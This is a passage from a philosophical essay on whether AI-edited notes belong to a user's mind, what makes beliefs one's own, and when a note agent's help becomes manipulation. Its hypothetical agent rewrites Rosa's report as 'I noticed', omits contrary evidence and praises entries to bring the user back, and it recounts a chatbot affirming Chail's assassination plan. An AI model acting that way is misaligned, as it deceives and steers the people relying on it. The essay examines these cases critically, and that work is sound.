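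This gives Otto a dilemma once an agent edits his notebook. If he checks every entry before believing it, as he would with a letter from someone he doesn't know well, he no longer endorses the notebook automatically. Automatic endorsement was one of the features that made the notebook part of his mind, so the more he checks, the weaker his claim to have an extended mind. But if he doesn't check, he will act on the agent's mistakes.

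Otto could escape the dilemma by checking entries when they are added and trusting them when he reads them. The conditions allow this, because past endorsement applies when an entry is written and automatic endorsement applies when it is read. The approval settings in Notion and Obsidian's *Vault Operator* already let users check entries this way. If Otto had to approve the line about Tuesdays, he could notice that his question marks were missing.

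By Karpathy's estimate, three reports added in an evening could leave Ana with up to 45 changed pages to approve. After the first few, she would probably start approving them without reading. Those approvals would look like past endorsement in the log, even though she had never considered what the changes said.

She could also trust her own entries more than the agent's pages. If she keeps her entries among the raw sources, which Karpathy's agent doesn't change, she can go on trusting them as Otto trusts the notebook he writes himself, and read the agent's pages more as she reads the local paper. Only her own entries would then count as part of her mind. This seems sensible, and Steph Ango recommended something similar for practical reasons, but it works only if she can tell at a glance which kind of page she is reading.

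Ana doesn't have to be suspicious all the time to be safe. Inga sometimes doubts her memory and looks up an address, and nobody concludes from this that her memory isn't part of her mind. Occasionally checking the agent's pages against the original entries would be similar. But if Ana checked them as a rule, the thesis that they are part of her mind would fail.

### When the notebook writes back

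Clark remains optimistic about extended minds in the age of generative AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources. He thinks that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of working with AI. By this argument, Ana's thinking was not wholly her own even before the agent arrived, since she already used paper, a calendar and Rosa. But it doesn't follow that every new resource becomes part of a mind as easily as paper did.

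Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the older theory doesn't fit generative AI because it assumed that tools have no purposes built into what they produce. When a tool only responds, the less its user notices it, the more fully the user controls it. They contrast this with an imaginary tennis racket that anticipates and corrects the player's swing, which the player hardly notices because it intervenes so smoothly. They also compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself under a potter's hands, guided by the history of pottery and everything the potter has made.

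Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended" cognition, combining "intended" and "extended", for cases where a system's contributions become part of how someone intentionally makes something and the person keeps some sense of having authored it. One of their examples is a person who says that a philosopher's writing is too… and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it as exactly what they meant. The system doesn't need intentions of its own. In their account, its output only has the structure of purposeful work, because it learned from what people wrote on purpose.

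Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo measure such collaborations by width and depth. Width is how much context the system uses, which can range from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the person's contributions and the system's interlock. At the shallow end, which they call conversation, the person and the system exchange finished texts or whole paragraphs. Midtended cognition is deeper, with contributions interlocking at the level of words, musical notes or small movements. A direct link to the brain would be deeper still.

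By this measure, most of what Ana's agent does is conversation, even though it has read all forty of her entries. It gives her a finished summary or a set of folders, and she responds. The clearest exception is when it completes her sentences. When the agent suggests "the loss of passing trade for small shops" halfway through a sentence and she accepts it, the sentence is midtended. This fits the evidence fairly well, since slanted autocomplete shifted attitudes more than a list of the same arguments did.

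The definition's weak point is that it relies on a sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but also out of trust, laziness, or fear that their own words would be worse. All of these can leave someone feeling like the author, and so can a bad memory, as Zindulka's experiment showed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that feeling like the author doesn't make a text authentically one's own. "Midtended" therefore describes well how a sentence came about, but Ana can't use it to tell whether the sentence says what she thinks.

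They also explain why a highly personal agent may be less part of its user than it seems. Otto made his notebook suit him, but a company tailors an agent to its customers, and the agent may also serve the company's interests. In their example, a diner can't decide on a wine, and a pair of smart glasses whispers the name of one that matches both the meal and the diner's tastes. Two other wines would have done as well, but the glasses suggest this one because its producer has paid. The diner might have chosen it anyway and can't tell the difference. An agent equally well tailored to Ana's style and worries could favour an advertiser's parking app whenever she wrote about the villages.

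Osler is more concerned with what happens when the shared thinking goes wrong. Otto might ask a chatbot with a record of their past conversations for his favourite places, and its answer might include an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art". He then spends the day looking for a museum that he "remembers". If the chatbot also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may come to remember a visit that never happened. On Osler's view, the chatbot is part of how Otto remembers, so the error is a failure of his remembering as well as a false statement, and he and the chatbot are hallucinating together.

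In other cases, the false belief starts with the person. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and he was well trained. He entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day with a loaded crossbow, and the police arrested him. Osler argues that the chatbot both stored and developed his plans and responded like another person who shared his view of the world, a combination that a journal can't provide.

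Chail was psychotic and heard voices, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. Its approval may have helped turn his beliefs into action, but Osler calls this idea speculative. One extreme case is also weak evidence of how often ordinary users come to share false beliefs with an agent. But part of the explanation applies to ordinary notes. Chatbots cannot independently check most of what people tell them about their lives, so they tend to build on it. When Osler asked Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother was supposedly hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepted the story and suggested talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer.

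Ana's agent is in the same position. It wasn't at the market and has only her word for what happened there. It might turn her hope that the closure will work into "Ana supports the closure", and later mention "growing evidence of public support" because she has written about the crowds several times. Her own account, repeated with more confidence than she gave it, may then sound to her like a second witness's. Osler says that people who reject the idea of shared thinking can still accept this worry, since it depends only on how the agent's answers affect its user.

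### What changes if the notes are part of her mind

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. If Ana's notes are part of her mind, this applies to the agent's edits. If the agent deleted "Closure, or the rain??", it would remove one of her doubts without giving her a reason she could reject. Even a helpful edit would be strange. If the agent corrected a wrong date, Ana would gain a true belief without having learned anything. And if the company's servers failed for a day, she would be without part of her memory until they were working again.

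If the notes are not part of Ana's mind, they are evidence about what she saw and thought, and she should weigh them as she would other evidence. Her own Saturday entry is good evidence, since she wrote it within hours of being there. The agent's page is weaker evidence wherever it goes beyond its sources. Its sentence about village drivers is no evidence beyond Rosa's remark, however often it is repeated. On this view, an agent that deletes the question about the rain makes Ana more likely to be misled when she reads the page, but it has not yet changed what she believes.

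The two views may therefore disagree about when the harm happens, but they agree more than one might expect about which edits are serious. A page Ana never opens fails the condition of reliable presence, so even Clark and Chalmers wouldn't count its contents among her beliefs. On their view, an edit changes her mind directly only if it is in notes she uses constantly and doesn't question, and those are also the notes in which false evidence would mislead her most. On both views, the more she relies on a page, the more reason she has to want to know when the agent changes it.

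Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion about action. They describe a taxi driver who has learned the city through a navigation app and could hardly find her way without it. What she can do depends on the app, whether it is part of her thinking or only a cause of it. Whether the app is part of her as an agent is a further question, they say, and answering it requires asking whether she controls what she does or something is manipulating her. They also distinguish a person extended by a tool from two agents working together, and they put AI extenders in the first group because such tools are not autonomous. Ana's note agent is harder to place, since it can file entries and raise questions without being told to. When it does, it may have more in common with a colleague than with the driver's app.

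The choice of view also affects how to judge Ana's mistake if her claim to the council about trade turns out to be false. If the agent's page was part of her mind, she misremembered, as anyone might. If it was evidence, she relied on a source she could have checked. The second description fits better, because she hadn't written the page or approved its wording. Even if she had checked the claim and it was true, the belief might not be fully hers, because even a belief in a person's own head can have been put there by somebody else.

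## What makes a belief one's own?

A hypnotist could leave Ana convinced that the street should close. She would hold that belief and vote on it, but it would be odd to call it her own. Carter's *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism* gives the example of Prometheus, tied to a ship so tightly that he can't move. He can still think for himself, but he would lose that freedom too if his captors drugged and hypnotised him. Applied to beliefs, this inner freedom is epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons.

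Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief one's own. Five accounts bear on Ana's notes, but most are about desires or knowledge, so they need some adjusting to fit belief.

### Five accounts of ownership

A belief can be Ana's even if she didn't produce it. She learned at school that the Earth goes round the Sun and has never checked it, but the belief is hers, not her teacher's. There is still a good argument for the simplest account, that a belief is hers if she produced it. Someone who has worked out a view herself usually knows what it rests on, so she knows what to give up when one of her facts turns out to be false. Origin is a better test for ideas, because an idea such as closing the street only at weekends came from someone even if nobody believes in the plan.

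Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account is about desires. Two addicts might want the same drug, but one wishes the craving didn't move him and the other is content that it does. For Frankfurt, only the second addict has made the desire his own, because it matches his higher-order volition (a want about which of his desires should move him to act). Whittingham, who criticises such accounts, calls them hierarchical because they put one privileged part of the self in control.

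Applied to belief, the account says that a belief is Ana's if she accepts it on reflection, wherever it came from. That gives the right answer in the Earth example, but nearly every belief would pass this test. People often have desires they reject, but they normally stop believing a claim once they judge it false. There are exceptions, such as a passenger who knows the statistics and is still sure the plane will crash. An addict can also reject a craving because he doesn't want to be the sort of person who has it, which would be a bad reason for rejecting a belief.

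The acceptance might also have come from somebody else, since a hypnotist who can implant a belief can presumably implant satisfaction with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt met worries of this kind by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to satisfaction, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". A sentence in a notebook can easily meet that standard, because a fluent line on a familiar page rarely makes anyone restless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that other philosophers add a condition: the endorsement must not take place in conditions that prevent reflection. The writer who pressed tab before reading to the end of each suggestion would probably fail this stricter test.

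John Christman asks how a person would react on learning where an attitude came from. He imagines a woman who suffered severe abuse as a child and has since rejected many of the traits she traces to her abuser. She still loves playing the piano, but she doesn't remember that her abuser taught her. If learning this would alienate her from her playing, then on Christman's account her playing isn't autonomous even now, while she does it contentedly. Alfred Mele looks instead at how the person actually acquired the attitude. On his account, an attitude isn't autonomous if it entered the person's mind by bypassing their capacities for thought and they can't get rid of it.

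Both were writing about the autonomy that matters for moral responsibility. Carter argues that Christman's test goes wrong when applied to belief, because someone's feelings about a source can be a poor guide to whether the source was any good. Suppose a man learned yesterday's temperature from an expert meteorologist, but recoils when he discovers the source because a meteorologist treated him badly as a child. His belief would fail the test, although nothing is wrong with how he got it. An enthusiast for merging people with machines might be delighted to learn that a chip had implanted a belief in him, but his delight wouldn't make the belief any more his own.

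Richard Moran's account was about belief from the start. When someone asks Ana whether she believes the closure will hurt trade, she normally answers by thinking about trade, not by inspecting her mind. Moran holds that a belief is hers if it depends on her reasons in this way. He contrasts this with a woman who accepts her psychoanalyst's word that she believes her brother betrayed her, but finds no betrayal when she thinks about what he did. The woman knows about her belief much as she might know about a stranger's belief.

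This explains why being able to defend a view seems so important. As a test of whether a belief is one's own, though, it may be too strict, since most people know the capital of Peru but could give no reason for believing it beyond having heard it somewhere. It may also let in beliefs that aren't one's own. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments argued coherently for answers they had never given, so people can produce reasons for a view that a researcher tricked them into taking as theirs.

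The remaining account comes from the theory of knowledge. In an example by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and makes him believe the correct reading. He doesn't know why he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never checks a thermometer. When he believes it is 104 degrees, his belief is true and the implant is reliable, but most epistemologists deny that he knows the temperature. John Greco and Duncan Pritchard explain this by saying that knowledge has to come from a person's own cognitive ability, and that the implant isn't integrated with the rest of Truetemp's thinking.

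Jennifer Lackey objected that people often gain knowledge for which someone else deserves most of the credit. A visitor who asks a passer-by in Chicago for directions to a famous tower ends up knowing the way, mainly because the passer-by did. Greco requires the believer's ability to be the main reason the belief is true. Pritchard agrees with Lackey that this is too strong, and requires only that ability contribute significantly. To explain ownership, the account must also stop requiring that the belief be true. If Ana counts customers carefully for three Saturdays and draws the wrong conclusion, that conclusion is still entirely her own.

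### Carter's test

J. Adam Carter thinks that Greco and Pritchard's explanation fails for a more sophisticated implant. This implant also gives Truetemp a good reason for his belief, makes him base the belief on that reason, and rewires his brain so that the new disposition is properly integrated with his others. Carter thinks Truetemp still doesn't know the temperature, and concludes that knowledge requires a belief to be autonomous as well as justified.

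A person's present state of mind also can't settle whether a belief is autonomous. Carter adapts Mele's case of two women with identical minds who both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. One read it in a book, and scientists brainwashed the other until her mind matched the first woman's. Only the woman who read it knows it, so the difference must lie in their pasts.

A belief fails the test Carter develops in *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences and, as a result, she can't easily enough give it up. "Pre-empted" covers a device implanted in a baby, who has no competences yet to bypass. A competence is an ability to get things right when in good shape and well placed to judge. The implant therefore still bypasses Truetemp's competences if he approves its beliefs in advance while drunk, or tosses a coin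 over each one in a room with no information.

A belief counts as one's own unless it meets both conditions, and Tweedt, in a review of *Autonomous knowledge*, thinks this admits too many beliefs. A device that rewired all of Truetemp's thinking could leave him willing to drop a belief when he met evidence against it. His belief would then count as his own, although Carter says that he isn't autonomous. Tweedt would keep only the condition about how the belief arose. But Carter included the other condition for a reason. If Truetemp examines an implanted belief, finds that the device is reliable and decides to keep the belief, he does seem to know the temperature. This may be because he examined the belief, not just because he could have dropped it. Requiring some actual scrutiny would answer Tweedt's objection without disqualifying every belief that originally bypassed the person's own thinking.

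A note agent would almost certainly pass Carter's test as it stands, because Ana reads what it writes, can doubt it, and can change her mind. The autocomplete experiments give some reason for caution, because people's attitudes stayed shifted after they learned that the assistant was slanted. But nobody had given them evidence against its position, so this doesn't show that they couldn't have changed their minds. Carter designed the test for brain implants, and passing it requires much less than thinking something through.

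### Nearly everything comes from somebody else

If beliefs supplied by other people didn't count as one's own, hardly anyone would have many beliefs of their own. Ana's come from teachers, books, newspapers and Rosa. Levy (2023) argues in *Against Intellectual Autonomy* that thinking well about what other people tell us means thinking with them, and that "intellectual autonomy" is at best a misleading name for this. Carter agrees with much of Levy's argument. In October 2026, Carter and Levy argued in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

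This objection defeats the origin account but not the other four, which all allow borrowed beliefs under some condition. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree and count both figuring things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason among its typical features. The objection does show that Ana's agent needn't threaten her autonomy merely by telling her things. If the agent reports a traffic count with a link to the survey, it does roughly what a good reference book does.

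A first-person sentence that an AI agent writes in Ana's notebook hides the fact that somebody else supplied it. When Ana reads "Rosa says the bakery took less", she can take into account that Rosa knows her own takings and also wants the parking back. If the agent has changed this to "I noticed the bakery was quieter", Ana can't assess Rosa as a source or go back to her with a question. She will treat the sentence as a memory, and people don't usually ask whether their own past self was competent and honest.

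Levy could reply that people forget their sources anyway. Ana can't say which teacher told her about the Sun, and some of the opinions she considers her own surely began in a newspaper. This is true, and it makes the notebook less exceptional. But someone who wonders whether she saw something herself or only heard about it would check her notes. If they contain a false "I noticed", she has written evidence for the wrong answer, whereas ordinary forgetting would only have left her uncertain.

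It also matters what the belief is about. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, which describes a research project led by Levy and Carter, suggests that deferring to others about facts is much less problematic than deferring about values. Taking an expert's word that vaccines are safe is less troubling than taking someone's word that individual welfare should come second to the community's. Much of what Ana is trying to settle concerns values, including how far her father's walk should count against a livelier street.

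People also learn what to care about from friends and novels, but a friend who tells Ana "you should worry more about your dad" leaves her to decide whether she agrees. If the agent writes "I'd accept some lost trade for a quieter street" in her notes, it presents the decision as one she has already made. Ana is the authority on whether she would accept that, and she may decide that she would because she reads that she already has.

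### One sentence under five accounts

Suppose in the eleventh week Ana finds this in her notes: "I've come round to thinking a later bus would help the villages more than extra parking, since parking is no use to people who can't drive." The agent wrote it when she asked for a tidy version, in her own voice, of several entries, and she has forgotten asking. She reads it and agrees. If a councillor challenged her, she could point out that no bus runs from the villages after one o'clock and that some people there have no car.

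The table shows whether the belief is hers under each account, in the original case and in two variations. Christman's and Mele's versions of the history account have separate rows because they differ.

| Account | She agrees, can defend it, and doesn't know the source | She learns that the agent wrote it | She agrees but can't defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | No | No | No |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, adapted) | Yes | Yes, if she still accepts it | Yes, if she has reflected at all |
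| History (Christman) | Depends on how she would react to the source | Her reaction shows the answer | Depends on how she would react |
| History (Mele, and Carter's test) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she could easily drop it |
| Answerability (Moran) | Yes | Yes, if her reasons still convince her | No, or not yet |
| Ability (Greco and Pritchard, adapted) | Yes, since she judged the argument herself | Yes | Only if trusting this note was a competent thing to do |

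In the original case, most of the accounts agree that the belief is hers, which seems right. The agent put the argument together, but she understands it and can answer for it. Clark and Chalmers require Otto to have accepted an entry in the past. She would not meet that condition, but this matters little once she has considered the sentence now.

Learning the source changes less than one might expect. In his book, Carter describes a new way of losing knowledge, by learning that one of your beliefs isn't autonomous. In Tweedt's example, a senior FBI official tells a man that one of his memories was implanted as part of a long experiment. Ana's discovery is milder, because learning who wrote the sentence doesn't suggest that anything compelled her to believe it. The bus timetable is the same whoever mentioned it, but she should give up the extra confidence she drew from "I've come round to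 thinking", which made the view sound like the product of weeks of reflection.

She might still recoil, and the belief would then not be hers by Christman's test, even though her reasons for it are as good as before. That result looks like the mistake about the meteorologist when the claim is about buses. It is more plausible when the sentence is about what she values, because "that isn't me" can be a good reason to cross out such a sentence.

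The accounts differ most when she can't defend the sentence. Suppose it simply sounds right to her, and she has no answer when the councillor asks why parking wouldn't do. If she had written the note herself, she could reasonably keep the belief, trusting that she had once thought it through, as people do with many beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten. Here she is trusting her past self about a question she never considered. The endorsement account doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on whether she accepts the belief now, and Carter's test doesn't because she could easily change her mind. Moran's account gives the better verdict in this case, but for forgotten facts it has to be combined with the belief's history, which can distinguish a belief whose grounds were forgotten from one that never had any.

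An observation is harder to make one's own than an argument. Ana could make the argument about the bus her own in an evening by thinking it through. But if the sentence said "I noticed that drivers from the villages stay away", reasoning would not be enough, and she would have to go and watch the car park.

### Credit and blame

Whether a belief is Ana's and whether she is to blame for acting on it are separate questions. Carter compares two drivers who crash while hallucinating. Somebody forced one of them to take the drugs, and the other chose to. The one who chose is responsible for the crash, although his mind was just as disordered. But choosing the source of a belief doesn't make the belief knowledge. If Truetemp had paid for his implant, he still wouldn't know the temperature. Similarly, choosing to use an agent could make Ana answerable for a false claim without making the thought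 behind it any more her own.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that a person can deserve blame for carelessness alone, even if they put little effort into a text, but deserves credit only if they show effort or talent, or make some sacrifice. People who publish AI-written text can therefore deserve full blame if it does harm but little credit if it does good. Porsdam Mann and colleagues followed their own recommendation on disclosure by stating that ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document for the article and submitting an appendix about it.

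The asymmetry would explain why Ana can be fully to blame for her unchecked claim about trade but deserve only limited credit for the weekend plan.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public judges this way. They had 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and put it online, where it did either good or harm. Robin had used a standard language model, a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing, or no model. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

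Robin got less credit for a helpful post when using a standard model than when using no model, by about 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.) Using a personalised model restored most of the lost credit. Robin got 14 to 18 points more with it than with the standard model in the UK, the US and Singapore, though in China the difference was small and not statistically significant. Credit for using a personalised model was not significantly lower than for using no model in any country.

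Blame depended much less on the tool. The type of model made no clear difference, apart from a small one in China that disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more when Robin used a model of any type. This goes beyond the theory, which predicted only that AI would leave blame unchanged.

Everyone read that Robin had only skimmed the post, so the results may not hold for someone who checks carefully. The extra credit for a personalised model is also hard to justify in Ana's case. Her agent can write in her style because she wrote forty entries, and she deserves credit for those, but none of them compares buses with parking. Listeners who recognised her style in the agent's sentence comparing the two might credit her with the thought because it sounded like her writing.

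### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

People also have to decide whether to claim AI-written text as their own. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a blog. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the others, they edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 text, chose one of three GPT-3 texts, or accepted the only one offered. They then said whether each postcard should belong to them or to the AI, and filled in the author's name.

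Participants felt that all three kinds of AI postcard were less their own than the one they had written. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author or co-author, and most signed with their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Participants did not clearly feel more ownership when they could edit the text than when they simply received it, but those who felt more in control of the content also felt more ownership. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference, though with 15 people in each group the study could easily have missed one.

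A larger follow-up with 96 people suggests the effect is much weaker. Participants picked authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 credited it. When the researchers told them that a human ghostwriter had written the text, 79 credited a human other than themselves. The two studies differed in other ways, but many people in the earlier one may have left out the AI because they were given an empty box marked "author" and didn't think of it. About a quarter still left it out when it was on the list. Some thought of it as a tool, and one compared it to Word or Google Docs.

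Draxler's participants knew where the text had come from when they signed it, whereas Zindulka's participants, after a week, often mistook the AI's ideas for their own. Draxler's study also provides little evidence about ownership of a view, because a postcard about a holiday nobody took expresses no belief. It measures ownership of wording. Ana could feel that the bus sentence isn't her writing and still hold the opinion in it as firmly as any other.

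Academic publishing has the same difficulty. Schuklenk grants in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that Earp and colleagues give good reasons to think generative AI will force people to split authorship into its parts. The Committee on Publication Ethics holds that an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. Levy replies in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025) that scientific authorship doesn't require this kind of responsibility. A post on The Ethics Blog defends a narrower requirement that each author answer for the part they understand and speak up if they suspect a problem elsewhere.

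That works for a team of scientists because, with luck, somebody understands each part. Applied to Ana's notes, it would leave nobody to answer for anything the agent wrote that she hadn't understood.

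## When does help with thinking become manipulation?

Ana can make an argument her own by thinking it through, whoever wrote it first, but the agent may still have treated her unfairly when it gave her the argument. A swindler's victim may reason carefully from facts the swindler chose for her. Philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and force, but they disagree about what sets it apart. Their disagreement matters for note agents because tags, links and questions are usually neither arguments nor force.

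### Four definitions and their counterexamples

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert, in this sense, if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A shopping app that worked out when a customer was tired and offered her a loan at that moment would fit the definition well.

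The usual counterexample is a guilt trip. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Nothing he does is hidden. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

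Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices. Whether a car salesman was manipulative would then depend on how alert his customer was, and governments might teach customers to be more alert when they should be restraining salesmen. This objection seems stronger than the cases, since someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that Zaire doesn't fully see how the adverts affect her.

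An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the idea covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but almost nothing that people ordinarily call manipulation, since even the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. If it is broadened to every influence that isn't rational, it includes graphic pictures of smoking's harms and even dressing up for a job interview.

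Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges the idea differently, by describing manipulators who use good reasons. One of them plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising people who lie. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told her was true, useful and fully engaged her reason, but if she later read his diary, she could fairly say he had been manipulating her.

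Noggle's own definition, from *Manipulative Actions* (1996), is that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in nearly all of these ways.

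Nagging is a problem for this definition, because a parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone to get some peace may not have acquired any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover this, arguing that the nagged parent also makes a mistake by acting against their own better judgement. Gorin thinks manipulators who use good reasons are also counterexamples to Noggle's definition. His second example is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She argues well for whatever policies are popular, but once elected she pursues unpopular climate policies. Noggle can fairly reply that her voters have a false belief about what she will do in office, and that the friend has a false belief about why she is getting such good advice.

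Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who disregards whether the method used will show that person any reasons for it. This covers the friend who plans to lie, because he would have given her bad advice if it had won her trust equally well. Klenk first called such influence careless, but now calls manipulators indifferent. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that "careless" made them sound lazy, when many scheme with great care.

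Klenk's definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. An applicant who wears a suit to an interview probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals a reason to hire him. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and suspects that this is often permissible, so he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. His definition may also miss some cases, such as a campaigner who sincerely wants people to see the reasons for her cause but never mentions a reason against it. She may be manipulating them, but she isn't indifferent to reasons.

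Some philosophers have given up looking for a definition because there are so many counterexamples. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen suspects that there may not be one, and argues that acts can only resemble clear cases of manipulation more or less closely. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence makes people suspicious, and whether that feature is a problem. The four definitions are still useful for this because each picks out a different feature.

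### Four acts in Ana's notes

Suppose that by the tenth week Ana has come to favour closing the street at weekends. In one evening, her agent does four things:

- It tags the note about her father's walk "car park".
- It asks her, "What's still stopping you from backing the weekend plan?"
- It links her note about the bakery to a news story about a town where shops sold more after a closure. The story is true. The agent also found an equally good report of a town where shops sold less, and left it out.
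- Under her latest entry it writes, "This is a really balanced way of looking at it."

| Act | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Bypasses reason | Leads to a faulty belief or emotion | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tag | No | No | No | No, if the agent chose it to describe the note |
| Leading question | Yes, if it relies on her missing what it assumes | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if it is meant to make her treat an open question as settled | Yes, if the agent chose it only because it gets people to agree |
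| One-sided link | Probably, since she can't see what is missing | No, since it gives her a real reason | Yes, if it is meant to give her a false overall picture | No, if the agent chose it to show her a reason |
| Praise | No, if she can see it for what it is | Only on the loose reading | Only if the entry doesn't deserve it | Yes, if the agent chose it to keep her writing |

The tag isn't manipulative under any of the definitions. Any tag would steer Ana a little, but that doesn't excuse whatever tag the agent picks. The encyclopedia entry shows why with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, Ana's agent has to file the note somewhere, but that wouldn't justify choosing "minor issues" to make her less likely to reread it.

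Noggle's 1996 paper might suggest that filing can't be manipulation. He distinguishes influencing a person from changing their circumstances, and likens the first to riding a horse and the second to herding sheep. An agent that moves Ana's notes seems to change only her circumstances. But if Clark and Chalmers are right that a notebook can be part of someone's mind, it is not so clear that the notes are only part of her circumstances.

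The definitions disagree most about the link. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that true statements can mislead, as when someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells her about recent crashes. Ana's link works similarly. Each fact is right, but she will think the evidence favours closure more than it does. Noggle's definition explains what is wrong with this, but under Klenk's the agent could be innocent if, like the sincere campaigner, it chose the story because it really does give Ana a reason.

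The praise produces the opposite result. If her entry is balanced, the comment is true and her pleasure is appropriate, so the praise is not manipulative under Noggle's definition. But suppose the agent would have praised any entry, because people who receive praise write more. Then the comment gives her no information about the entry, although she will probably take it as a second opinion. Klenk's definition explains this case better than the others.

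No single definition works well for all four acts. Together, the definitions suggest asking whether the agent has left Ana with a fair picture and why it chose that particular tag, question, link or comment. The first question can be checked against her notes and the agent's sources. The second is harder to answer because it is unclear whether a note agent has reasons for what it does.

### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

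People can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be their purpose, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for someone to want a result and be reckless about how they get it. So a note agent's lack of conscious intentions wouldn't by itself show that it can't manipulate anyone.

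Carroll and colleagues analyze manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Suppose a company rewards Ana's agent whenever she opens her notes the next day. If praise puts her in a good mood, and a good mood makes her more likely to come back, then the agent has an incentive to praise her, even if nobody at the company wanted it to flatter anyone. Carroll and colleagues draw such situations as diagrams, with arrows running from the system's action to its reward. If one of the routes passes through a person's mood or opinions, the system has an incentive to change them.

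Having an incentive doesn't mean that the agent acts on it, because it may never have learned in training that praise works. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they define without reference to consciousness. A system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a more practical test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The agent called Ana's entry balanced. If it would have written something more critical had she been certain to open her notes tomorrow, it praised her in order to bring her back.

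A company could try a version of this experiment on its own agent, but Ana could not. Carroll and colleagues say there is no agreed way to measure intent in AI systems. They are also reluctant to leave intent out of the definition of manipulation, because a system that tries behaviours at random could then count as manipulative after a single accident.

Covertness and harm are no easier to measure. People can be wrong about whether a system influenced them, and asking them about it may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers need to know how someone would have changed without the system. Ana's opinion would have changed over ten weeks anyway, and nobody can say what it would be now if she had kept her notes on paper. Even with that information, supporters and opponents of closing the street would disagree about whether the change had harmed her.

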